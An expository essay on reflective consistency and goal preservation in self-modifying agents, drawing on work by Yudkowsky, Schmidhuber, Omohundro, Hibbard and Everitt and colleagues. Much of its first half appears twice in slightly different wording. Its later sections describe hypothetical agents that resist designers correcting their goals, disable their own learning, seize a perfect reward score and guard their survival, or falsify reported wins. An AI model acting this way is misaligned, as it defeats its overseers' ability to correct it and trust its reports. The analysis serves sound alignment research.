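# Reflective consistency in self-modifying agents: a design goal or a side effect of maximising expected utility

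## What it means for an agent to approve of its own design

An agent that can examine, and perhaps change, how it makes decisions is reflectively consistent if it can look over its own design and approve the construction of another agent of the same design. The subject is part of decision theory, the study of how choices should follow from beliefs and values, and of agent foundations, a younger field that applies the same question to agents able to copy, inspect or rewrite themselves. AI safety researchers have done much of the work on it, because a program could have access to its own source code in a way that no person has access to her own brain. The definition also applies to people. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2010) has in mind either a self-modifying AI or, "more mundanely", a human being weighing different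 philosophies of decision.

### An agent and its successor

An agent in this literature has three parts. It has beliefs, in the form of probabilities. It has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. And it has a decision procedure, the rule by which it turns its beliefs and values into a choice. Most decision theorists start from the rule that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

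EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose a program can send a parcel across a river by bridge or by ferry. An on-time delivery has a utility of 20 and a late one a utility of 5. The bridge is open with probability 0.7, and if it is closed, the parcel arrives late. The ferry is always on time, but its fare reduces the utility to 12. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5, so a program that maximises expected utility chooses the bridge. A second program with the same beliefs and values, differing only in its decision procedure, would choose the ferry if its rule were to pick the option with the better worst outcome (12 for the ferry, 5 for the bridge).

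Suppose the first program can edit its own code overnight, and one possible edit is to install the cautious rule. It can only use its current rule to decide whether to make that edit. Under that rule, it leaves the code alone, because tomorrow's parcel will then go over the bridge, for an expected utility of 15.5, whereas the cautious rule would send it by ferry, for an expected utility of 12.

That sum does not depend on whether the program that acts tomorrow is "the same" program. If today's program wrote a new one in a separate file and shut itself down, the same parcel would cross the same bridge. It is therefore convenient to treat self-modification as building a successor, meaning whatever agent acts afterwards, and to treat leaving oneself alone as building an exact copy. Editing oneself and building a replacement can still lead to different outcomes, which an agent can include in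 its utilities like any others. An agent that values its own survival for its own sake will care which of the two it is doing, and an old machine may keep running after a new one is built and compete with it for the same parcels.

### Consistency and stability

An agent approves of a successor, in the sense that matters here, if its present decision procedure, working from its present beliefs and utilities, would let it build that successor. Take all the successors an agent could build, and collect the ones it would approve. The agent's design is reflectively consistent if that collection includes an agent of the same design. The design is reflectively stable in some feature if every agent in the collection shares the feature. Stability is the stronger demand, since it rules out approving of anything that lacks the feature, where consistency only asks that the agent not rule out its own kind.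 (An agent that approves of no successor whatever meets the definition of stability for free. Leave that agent aside.)

The standard example for distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold and otherwise does nothing. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment, uses this example. Suppose the threshold is 10 and someone offers the agent a successor that is also a satisficer. The agent estimates that building it has an expected utility of 12. This is above the threshold, so the agent approves, and its design is reflectively consistent. If someone then offers it a successor that maximises expected utility, and it estimates the expected utility of building that one at 15, it approves again. Satisficing is therefore not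 reflectively stable, because the agent approves of a maximiser as readily as it approves of its own kind.

The satisficer's utility function ranks the successor worth 15 higher, but its decision procedure doesn't act on that ranking once both options are good enough. Which one it builds may depend on which it looks at first. A maximiser offered the same pair would build the maximiser. A lineage of satisficers may therefore continue for many generations, then produce a maximiser and never return to satisficing. Researchers say that a property tiles if it persists through an unlimited chain of successors, each approved by the one before. The satisficer shows that self-approval at one step does not guarantee tiling.

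Whether an agent approves of its own design also depends on which successors it can choose from. If the maximising successor needed so much computing time that the satisficer valued it at 9, the satisficer would reject it and might approve only of other satisficers from that set of options. One example cannot verify that a design is stable without qualification, because that claim covers every set of options the agent is likely to face.

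The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, is an imaginary agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. It predicts that a successor that wants stamps would make stamps and very few paperclips. Under ordinary circumstances it therefore approves only of successors that also want paperclips, so wanting paperclips is reflectively stable. (Showing why this holds for utility functions in general, and where it fails, takes a proof with some substantial assumptions.) The same agent will replace its hardware, its planning software or its model of the steel market whenever that yields more paperclips. An agent can therefore be reflectively stable in some respects and not others. For example, it can have stable goals and still prefer a different decision procedure.

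Under an older definition, given in Yudkowsky, a decision procedure is reflectively *in*consistent whenever an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this is equivalent to the definition by approval, except in ties, because such an agent approves only of the best available option and so does not approve of its own design if another is better. For the satisficer, the two definitions may give different results, depending on whether an agent content with a successor worth 12 can be said to "wish" for one worth 15. The definition by approval avoids this question about the meaning of the word.

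### Coherence, dynamic consistency and reflective equilibrium

Three other ideas sit close to reflective consistency, and writers sometimes slide between them.

The first is coherence of preference at a single moment, which an agent has if some utility function and some set of probabilities would account for all its current choices. The French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 a pattern of choice that fails the test. Here is the version in Yudkowsky. Gamble A pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Gamble B pays $2,400 for certain. Gamble C pays $2,500 with probability 33/100, and gamble D pays $2,400 with probability 34/100. Many people prefer B to A and also prefer C to D. Set the utility of getting nothing at zero. Preferring B to A then means that

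U($2,400) > 33/34 × U($2,500)

and multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

34/100 × U($2,400) > 33/100 × U($2,500)

which is a preference for D over C. No utility function over the sums of money fits both of the popular choices. C and D are simply a 34 in 100 chance of getting to play A and B.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* starts from choices that an agent has to spread out over time, and reports that the theory has helped explain self-destructive addiction, among other things. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states one direction of the idea more exactly, as the principle that any rationally choosable plan is rationally implementable. A plan specifies an act for each point at which the agent will have to choose. It is rationally choosable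 if the agent could rationally pick it from a menu of whole plans, and rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what it says. Schwarz applies the principle to cases where no relevant news arrives along the way. This restriction matters because an agent can change its plan in response to news, such as by cancelling a picnic when it rains, without being inconsistent.

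*Updateless Decision Theory* uses the example of snoozing an alarm to introduce updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. Many economists model people as hyperbolic discounters, who give less weight to more distant rewards and whose relative weighting of two rewards shifts as both draw near. Suppose the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the hours until it arrives. Extra sleep at seven o'clock has a size of 10, and an unhurried breakfast at eight has a size of 18. At eleven the night before, the sleep is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, and the breakfast is worth 18/10, or 1.8, so the sleeper sets the alarm. At seven in the morning, the sleep is worth 10 and the breakfast is worth 18/2, or 9, so she turns it off. Her preferences are coherent at each of these times, but they change between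 the two.

Incoherent preferences can also make an agent lose money over time. Yudkowsky sets up a game for someone with the Allais preferences. At noon the host rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at five past, the host checks a switch, which starts at Y. If it is at Y, he pays $2,400. If it is at X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $2,500 unless it lands on 34. Before noon, the player prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If she is still in the game after the noon roll, she prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to Y, where it started, and has lost two cents.

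People who expect their preferences to reverse can restrict their later choices in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens sang. Doing so has some drawback, even if only a minor one. The philosopher Edward McClennen, on whom Yudkowsky draws here, called this a retreat to second best and argued that an agent does better if it can resolve on a plan and carry it out. Yudkowsky argues that it is better still for an agent to decide in a way that needs no resolve.

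At eleven o'clock, the sleeper wants the person who wakes at seven to weigh things as she does now, and she would rewrite that person if she could. She therefore does not approve of her own design. Any dynamically inconsistent maximiser is also reflectively inconsistent in this way, because it wants its future self to decide differently. However, an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent, since it may want a different decision procedure even if its own preferences never reverse. Agents that follow causal decision theory are the best-known example.

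Reflective equilibrium, the last of the three, comes from moral philosophy, where John Rawls made the term familiar. A person is in reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her particular judgments and her general principles until they fit each other. For example, someone who believes that promises bind without exception might imagine a promise that she could keep only by letting a stranger drown. She may then give up the principle, qualify it, or decide that her judgment about the stranger was wrong. An agent, by contrast, may approve of its own design at the first attempt without revising anything, because it examines its procedure using that same procedure.

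A footnote in Yudkowsky has an example that I find hard to improve on.

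## What it means for an agent to approve of its own design

An agent that can examine, and perhaps change, the way it makes decisions is reflectively consistent if, on examining its own design, it can approve the construction of another agent of the same design. Reflective consistency is a topic in decision theory, which studies how choices should follow from beliefs and values, and in agent foundations, a younger field that applies the same question to agents able to copy, inspect or rewrite themselves. AI safety researchers have done much of the work on it, because a program could have access to its own source code in a way that no person has access to her own brain. The definition also covers people. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies it to a self-modifying AI or, "more mundanely", a human being who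 is weighing up different philosophies of decision.

### An agent and its successor

An agent in this literature has beliefs, in the form of probabilities. It has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. And it has a decision procedure, the rule by which it turns its beliefs and values into a choice. Most decision theorists start from the rule that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

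EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose a program routes parcels across a river by bridge or ferry. An on-time delivery has a utility of 20 and a late one a utility of 5. The bridge is open with probability 0.7, and if it is closed, the parcel arrives late. The ferry is always on time, but its fare reduces the utility to 12. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5, so a program that maximises expected utility chooses the bridge. Another program could have the same beliefs and values but a different decision procedure, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would choose the ferry, because the ferry's worst outcome has a utility of 12 and the bridge's has a utility of 5.

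Suppose the first program can edit its own code overnight, and one possible edit is to install the cautious rule. It can only use its current rule to decide whether to make that edit. Tomorrow's parcel will go over the bridge if the program leaves its code alone, for an expected utility of 15.5, and by ferry if it installs the cautious rule, for an expected utility of 12. Because 15.5 is higher, it leaves its code alone.

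That sum does not depend on whether the agent that acts tomorrow is "the same" program. If the program instead wrote a new program in a separate file and shut itself down, the same parcel would cross the same bridge. It is therefore convenient to treat self-modification as building a successor, meaning whatever agent acts afterwards, and leaving oneself alone as building an exact copy. Editing oneself and building a replacement are not always equivalent, but the differences are differences between outcomes, so an agent can include them in its utilities. For example, an agent that values its own survival as such will care which of the two it is doing, and the old machine may keep running next to the new one and compete for the same parcels.

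### Consistency and stability

An agent approves of a successor, in the sense that matters here, if its present decision procedure, working from its present beliefs and utilities, would let it build that successor. Take all the successors an agent could build, and collect the ones it would approve. The agent's design is reflectively consistent if that collection includes an agent of the same design. The design is reflectively stable in some feature if every agent in the collection shares the feature. Stability is the stronger demand, since it rules out approving of anything that lacks the feature, where consistency only asks that the agent not rule out its own kind. (An agent that approves of no successor whatever meets the definition of stability for free. Leave that agent aside.)

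The usual example for distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold and otherwise does nothing. The example appears in the Arbital article *Reflective stability*. If the threshold is 10 and the agent estimates that building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12, it approves, so its design is reflectively consistent. But if it estimates that building an expected utility maximiser has an expected utility of 15, it approves of that just as readily, so satisficing is not reflectively stable.

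The satisficer's utility function ranks the successor worth 15 higher, but its decision procedure doesn't act on that ranking once both options are good enough. Which successor it builds may depend on which one it considers first. A maximiser offered the same pair would build the maximiser and reject the satisficer. A lineage of satisficers may therefore continue for many generations, then switch to maximising and never switch back. Researchers say that a property tiles if it persists through an unlimited chain of successors in which each agent approves of the next. The satisficer shows that self-approval at one step doesn't guarantee tiling.

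Whether an agent approves of its own design also depends on the options available. If the maximising successor needed so much computing time that the satisficer valued it at 9, the satisficer would refuse it and might approve only of other satisficers from that set of options. Calling a design stable without qualification makes a claim about every set of options the agent is likely to meet, which one example is not enough to check.

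A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. If it considers a successor that wants stamps, it predicts that the successor would make stamps and very few paperclips, so it rejects the design. Under ordinary circumstances it approves only of successors that also want paperclips, so wanting paperclips is reflectively stable. (Showing why this holds for utility functions in general, and where it fails, takes a proof with some substantial assumptions.) The same agent will replace its hardware, its planning software or its model of the steel market whenever that yields more paperclips. Stability therefore has to be assessed separately for each part of an agent, since an agent can have stable goals and still want to replace its decision procedure.

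Yudkowsky gives an older definition based on wishing, in which a decision procedure is reflectively *in*consistent whenever an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this is equivalent to the definition by approval, except in ties, because such an agent approves only of the best available option and so disapproves of its own design if another is better. For the satisficer, the two definitions may differ. If it is content with a successor worth 12, whether it "wishes" for one worth 15 depends on what "wishes" means, a question the definition by approval avoids.

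### Coherence, dynamic consistency and reflective equilibrium

Some neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with reflective consistency. Coherence of preference at a single moment is one. An agent has it if some utility function and some set of probabilities would account for all its current choices. The French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 a pattern of choice that fails the test. In Yudkowsky's version, gamble A pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing, while gamble B pays $2,400 for certain. Gamble C pays $2,500 with probability 33/100, and gamble D pays $2,400 with probability 34/100. Many people prefer B to A and also prefer C to D. Set the utility of getting nothing at zero. Preferring B to A then means that

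U($2,400) > 33/34 × U($2,500)

and multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

34/100 × U($2,400) > 33/100 × U($2,500)

which is a preference for D over C. No utility function over the sums of money fits both of the popular choices. C and D are simply a 34 in 100 chance of getting to play A and B.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states one direction of this idea more exactly, as the principle that any rationally choosable plan is rationally implementable. A plan specifies an act for each point at which the agent will have to choose. It is rationally choosable if the agent could rationally pick it from a menu of whole plans, and rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what the plan says. Schwarz applies the principle to cases where no relevant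 news arrives along the way. This restriction matters because changing a plan in response to news, such as cancelling a picnic when it rains, is not inconsistent.

*Updateless Decision Theory* uses the everyday example of snoozing an alarm. It introduces the theory of that name (UDT), on which an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. Behavioural economists often model people as hyperbolic discounters, who give less weight to later rewards, by a formula under which the relative weights shift as the rewards draw near. Suppose a reward's present worth is its size divided by one plus the hours of waiting. Extra sleep at seven o'clock has a size of 10, and an unhurried breakfast at eight has a size of 18. At eleven the night before, the sleep is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, and the breakfast 18/10, or 1.8, so the sleeper sets the alarm. At seven in the morning,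 the sleep is worth 10 and the breakfast 18/2, or 9, so she turns it off. Her preferences are coherent at both times, but they have changed overnight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, work on choices spread out over time has also helped explain more serious problems, including self-destructive addiction.

Preferences that are incoherent at one moment can also lose an agent money over time. Yudkowsky sets up a game for someone with the Allais preferences. At noon the host rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at five past, the payout depends on a switch. If the switch is at Y, the host pays $2,400; if it is at X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $2,500 unless it lands on 34. The switch begins at Y. Before noon the player faces C and D, prefers C, and pays a penny to move the switch to X. If she is still in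 the game after the noon roll, she faces A and B, prefers B, and pays another penny to move the switch back to Y, so she has spent two cents to leave it where it started.

People who foresee such a reversal can restrain themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens sang. Such restraints have some drawback, even if it is small. The philosopher Edward McClennen, on whom Yudkowsky draws here, regarded this approach as second best, and argued that an agent does better if it can resolve on a plan and carry it out. Yudkowsky thinks an agent does better still if its way of making decisions requires no resolve.

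At eleven o'clock, the sleeper wants the self who wakes at seven to weigh things as she does now. She would rewrite that later self if she could, so she does not approve of her own design. Yudkowsky holds that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wants its future self to decide differently. The converse is not true, because an agent may want a different decision procedure even if its preferences between outcomes never reverse.

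Reflective equilibrium comes from moral philosophy, where John Rawls made the term familiar. A person is in reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her particular judgments and her general principles to one another until they fit. Suppose she believes that promises bind without exception, then imagines a promise she could keep only by letting a stranger drown. She may give up the principle, qualify it, or decide that her judgment about the stranger was wrong. An agent examining its own design, by contrast, uses the same procedure it is examining, and may approve of it at the first attempt without revising anything.

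Yudkowsky has a neat example of this in a footnote. Imagine an agent that always takes whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. Ask it to choose a decision theory, and it chooses "alphabetical", because no known decision theory comes earlier in the alphabet. It is consistent under reflection, and it has not reflected on anything. (Somebody could presumably unseat it by publishing an "aardvark theory", which is another reminder that approval depends on the menu.)

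### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Expected utility is calculated using the probability of each outcome "given the act", and decision theorists disagree about what that phrase should mean. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT takes the dependence of outcome probabilities on the act to be causal rather than merely evidential. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent should do whatever it would be gladdest to learn that it had done.

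An invented medical case in Yudkowsky shows the attraction of causal decision theory (CDT). In it, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene that makes people prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing gum is evidence that one has the gene, but it lowers the risk whether or not one has it, so under CDT one should chew. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that one should abstain, though some of its defenders dispute this, and abstaining looks like a mistake.

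Newcomb's problem challenges the opposing view. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A being called the Predictor, which has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The player may take only box B or both boxes. The Predictor has put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted that the player would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The Predictor has already left, and the player's choice cannot change what is in B.

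| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes. Let p be the player's probability that B is full. Since the choice has no effect on the contents, p is the same for either act. If we treat dollars as utilities, taking only B is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. Decision theorists call this an argument from dominance, because one act is better in each column of the table.

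An evidential decision theorist lets the probability that B contains $1,000,000 vary with the player's choice. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten, a player who takes only B can expect 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and a player who takes both can expect 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. Nozick presented the case as one in which dominance conflicts with maximising expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its history of causal decision theory with it.

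An agent that runs CDT and hears of the game before the Predictor makes its forecast would rather be running a different decision theory. The case therefore matters for self-approval, regardless of who is right about the boxes. Because the agent prefers more money to less throughout, Yudkowsky allows that defenders of CDT may contest the charge of dynamic inconsistency. But he thinks they have to concede as a fact that CDT is reflectively inconsistent, however much or little importance they give it.

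### Evidence or aim

An agent that examines its own design and would prefer a different one has found a fault, or at least a cost, by its own standards. It is less clear what an observer learns when an agent approves of its design. The alphabetiser approves of its own, and so does another of Yudkowsky's hypothetical agents, a causal reasoner that values its way of thinking so highly that no sum of money could persuade it to adopt another. Yudkowsky says this agent is consistent, but "only trivially so", because its approval comes directly from the enormous value it places on its own procedure.

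Goals raise the same difficulty. A paperclip maximiser wants to go on wanting paperclips, just as an agent that wants human beings to flourish wants to go on wanting that. Yudkowsky (2016) calls this a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, meaning a feature that can take several values, any of which an agent would want to keep if it had it. He contrasts this with ordinary incompetence, such as being bad at poker or not understanding general relativity, which a self-improving AI can be expected to overcome as it gets better at things in general. Wrong goals do not disappear that way, and he suspects the same is true of decision theories and of the prior probabilities from which an agent starts. So one question is whether an agent's approval of its own design makes its values or reasoning more likely to be right, and whether it is any reason to trust the agent.

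People who build agents value reflective consistency for a different reason, which is that it can preserve an agent's other properties. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that giving a highly capable AI system good properties at the start is not enough if the system may later have a motive to modify or remove its safeguards. Designers therefore want to know which properties will persist. However, reflective consistency protects a bad design as well as a good one. An unfinished note in Arbital's entry on stability anticipates readers who wrongly conclude from this that *unstable* agents are preferable, because they dislike the idea of a paperclip maximiser remaining one.

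The designer may not have to settle everything in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's article that there are two ways to get such features right. The first is to work out the correct settings and build a consistent system that has them. The second, which he finds more promising, is to build a system that defers to human judgment and would give up its interim decision theory for whatever its overseers endorsed on reflection. Such a system would be built to favour replacing part of its own design.

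The parcel program kept its rule because the bridge was worth 15.5 and the ferry 12; consistency did not enter the calculation. In *Advice for the Steady*, a dissertation on instrumental rationality (the rationality of means to ends), Thoma (2017) argues that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable across times and contexts. If something similar is true of reflective consistency, an agent without that desire may not be required to be reflectively consistent. Should an agent, or its designer, aim at reflective consistency at all, or aim only at what it values and accept whatever consistency follows?

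## Why an agent that maximises expected utility keeps its goals

An agent may keep its goals permanently without ever aiming to. Writers on the subject usually make this argument with an example about Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Somebody offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he expects that he would kill people if he took it, and he thinks those deaths would be bad. He needs no opinion about whether a person ought to keep the same values from one year to the next.

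For an agent that can rewrite itself, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent foresees what a rewrite will do, including how its successor will act.
2. It scores each resulting future by the utility function it has now.
3. A successor with a different goal would bring about less of what the agent now values than a successor with the same goal.
4. The agent takes the option with the highest expected score.

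If all four premises hold, the agent rejects the rewrite. Unlike the other three, the premise about successors with different goals describes the agent's surroundings as well as the agent, and it may hold for some rewrites but not others.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a factory for a year. If it leaves its goal alone, there is a 90% chance that the factory makes 1,000,000 paperclips and a 10% chance that a breakdown limits it to 200,000. If it rewrites itself to want stamps, the factory prints 3,000,000 stamps and makes 5,000 paperclips to hold the sheets together. The agent counts only paperclips, so:

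EU(keep the goal) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = 920,000

EU(switch to stamps) = 5,000

An agent that maximises expected utility keeps its goal because it uses that goal to rank its options, including the option of changing the goal. Suppose the agent running a factory could turn itself into a stamp maximiser. A stamp maximiser would favour the change, but the agent doesn't yet have that goal when it makes the choice.

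Neither line includes a term for keeping the current goal. If the successor that values stamps would somehow make 2,000,000 paperclips, the agent would change its goal to stamps.

People knowingly take steps that change their values, such as travelling, getting an education or starting a family, which is a reason to be careful about extending the conclusion from expected utility maximisers to minds in general. These examples don't refute the argument, because it covers only agents that satisfy its premises, and someone who decides to have a child probably isn't judging the next twenty years by her present priorities alone.

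### From the Gödel machine to Proposition 4

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the comparison with the present utility function part of a machine's design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the costs and rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

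u(switch to the new program now) > u(go on running the present program)

where u is the present utility function. Going on with the present program includes going on with the search, so a rewrite that passes the test is also better than waiting for some other rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the utility function and the axioms, provided that the axioms are consistent. (The machine has to pass up any improvement that it cannot prove to be one.)

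Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to change its utility function, which is part of its code, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. The machine may also delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, in an environment where the most rewarding thing to do is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. Unlike an agent that valued its own way of thinking, it has no reason to hesitate if deleting that software increases expected utility.

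A few years later, Stephen Omohundro (2007) made the claim for AI systems generally. He argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He also argues that self-improving systems will be driven to express their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) list three kinds of exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. The first is an agent that has preferences about the form of its own utility function. The second is an agent whose utility function takes a lot of memory to store. For example, an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false could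 save memory by deleting the half that no longer applied once it had a proof. The third is an agent that has to deal with other agents who can see what it wants. It may gain by adding, say, a taste for revenge that deters attackers.

Omohundro argued in prose. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a proof for a mathematical model of an agent that chooses its own successor. In this model a policy function looks at the history so far and returns both an act to perform now and the policy function to use next. The value of a policy function π after a history h is

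v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the act that π picks, π′ is the policy function it hands over to, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The value after an act is an average over what the agent might observe next. The same u appears at every step, however often the agent has rewritten itself in the meantime. The agent, π\*, always chooses the act and the successor with the highest value. Proposition 4 is that it always chooses itself as the successor.

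Hibbard proves this by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π\* switches to a different policy function because doing so has a strictly higher value than continuing with π\*. Since these values are averages over the next observation, the new policy must do better than π\* after at least one observation. But after that observation π\* would choose the best available act and successor, and whatever the new policy chooses is among the available options. So the new policy can't do better than π\*, which contradicts the assumption.

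The proposition covers changes to the utility function and to how the agent discounts the future. The agent can still learn, because in Hibbard's model it improves its predictions by looking back over its history, without changing its policy function.

Two of Hibbard's assumptions are important. The first is that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and the second is that the agent changes its policy function only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks the second is reasonable because a rewrite that gains nothing is not worth the trouble. But he adds this rule to expected utility maximisation, which does not specify how to choose between options with equal expected utility. Schmidhuber also considers a Gödel machine that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will not make things worse, and such a machine could keep rewriting itself indefinitely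 without gaining anything.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removes the rule about ties and works out what happens to agents that value the future differently.

At each step of the model, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent senses. The agent's belief assigns a probability above zero to every possible percept, given the actions and percepts so far. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and it discounts later steps by a factor of γ per step, so its total utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

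To include self-modification, the model defines each action as having two parts, what the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns an action. In a second version, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy. The agent can make almost any such change at any time, although some policies can't be picked because there are more policies than there can be names for them. This is deliberately more power than any real agent has, because a proof that such an agent will not modify itself also covers agents with fewer opportunities to do so.

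Everitt and colleagues also assume that utilities and beliefs are "modification-independent", meaning that two histories that differ only in the agent's rewrites of itself get the same utility and lead to the same predictions. This rules out any penalty for self-modification. They point out that a designer could try to protect an agent's goals by making it dislike every rewrite, but it would then also refuse harmless ones, such as faster code that behaves in the same way. Their model therefore explicitly assumes the side-effect claim, that if the agent keeps its goals, it does not do so because it prefers to keep them.

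They then define three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Policy expected to choose future actions | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

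Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it types the command to install a function that always returns 1. Theorem 14 shows that a policy of always installing this function is optimal for such an agent. Every step then scores 1, and the total is 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. The agent's chess moves no longer affect its score. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its successor will act. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and may be hard to stop. In a more benign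 case, it may be indifferent to being shut down.

It is debatable whether this agent has changed its goal. Miller and colleagues discuss an AI that picks an easily satisfied utility function, and think its designers were wrong about its goal, which was always a high number on an internal meter, with winning games as a means to that. On this description the hedonistic agent is no exception, because it wanted high readings before it typed the command and has them afterwards. This description seems right, but it makes the premise about present utility less informative than it looks. Using the argument to predict what an agent will preserve requires knowing which quantity the agent is maximising, and that may not be the function labelled "utility" in its code.

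An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, as the argument requires, but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. Agents whose designers treat them as separate from the world they act on are typically like this. Theorem 15 states that two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same value for an ignorant agent. This is because the agent expects its old policy to choose its later actions either way, and its utilities and beliefs take no account of rewrites. The agent may therefore choose a rewrite that wrecks its circuits, without preferring harm, because it doesn't foresee the effect.

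Everitt and colleagues observe that Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents. Such an agent rates all rewrites equally, so the only thing that stops it from making one is the rule that a rewrite must be a strict improvement.

Realistic agents don't need the rule. By Theorem 16, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts picks actions worth exactly as much, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have picked. This holds whatever percepts come in and however the agent breaks ties. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some percept. The agent gives that percept a probability above zero, so handing over to this successor has a strictly lower expected value than performing the same action in the world and handing over to the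 original policy. An optimal policy would therefore not choose that successor. Since the first policy is optimal, every later one is too, which in the vocabulary of tiling means that acting optimally by the original utility function tiles.

A realistic chess agent would leave the command alone, because it foresees that a successor guaranteed a perfect score would play worse chess. (It might still tamper with the chess program so that it reported false wins, which is a different problem.) The theorem covers only situations that the agent gets into. A later policy may contain terrible instructions for histories that cannot arise while the agent follows its policy, since those instructions do not lower its expected utility.

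Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the realistic standard is the expected value of the original utility function. That seems a fair description of the whole argument for goal preservation. The substantive question is which agents meet the standard. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. These two conditions are the premises about foresight and present scoring.

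Realistic agents sometimes modify their own code. Suppose a designer builds an agent whose utility function is meant to change as the agent learns what people want. A future in which the agent acts on a different function is worse by its present one, so it will rewrite itself to stop learning. A realistic agent may also delete a routine that makes it occasionally try unfamiliar actions, if those trials lower its expected utility. It will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goals.

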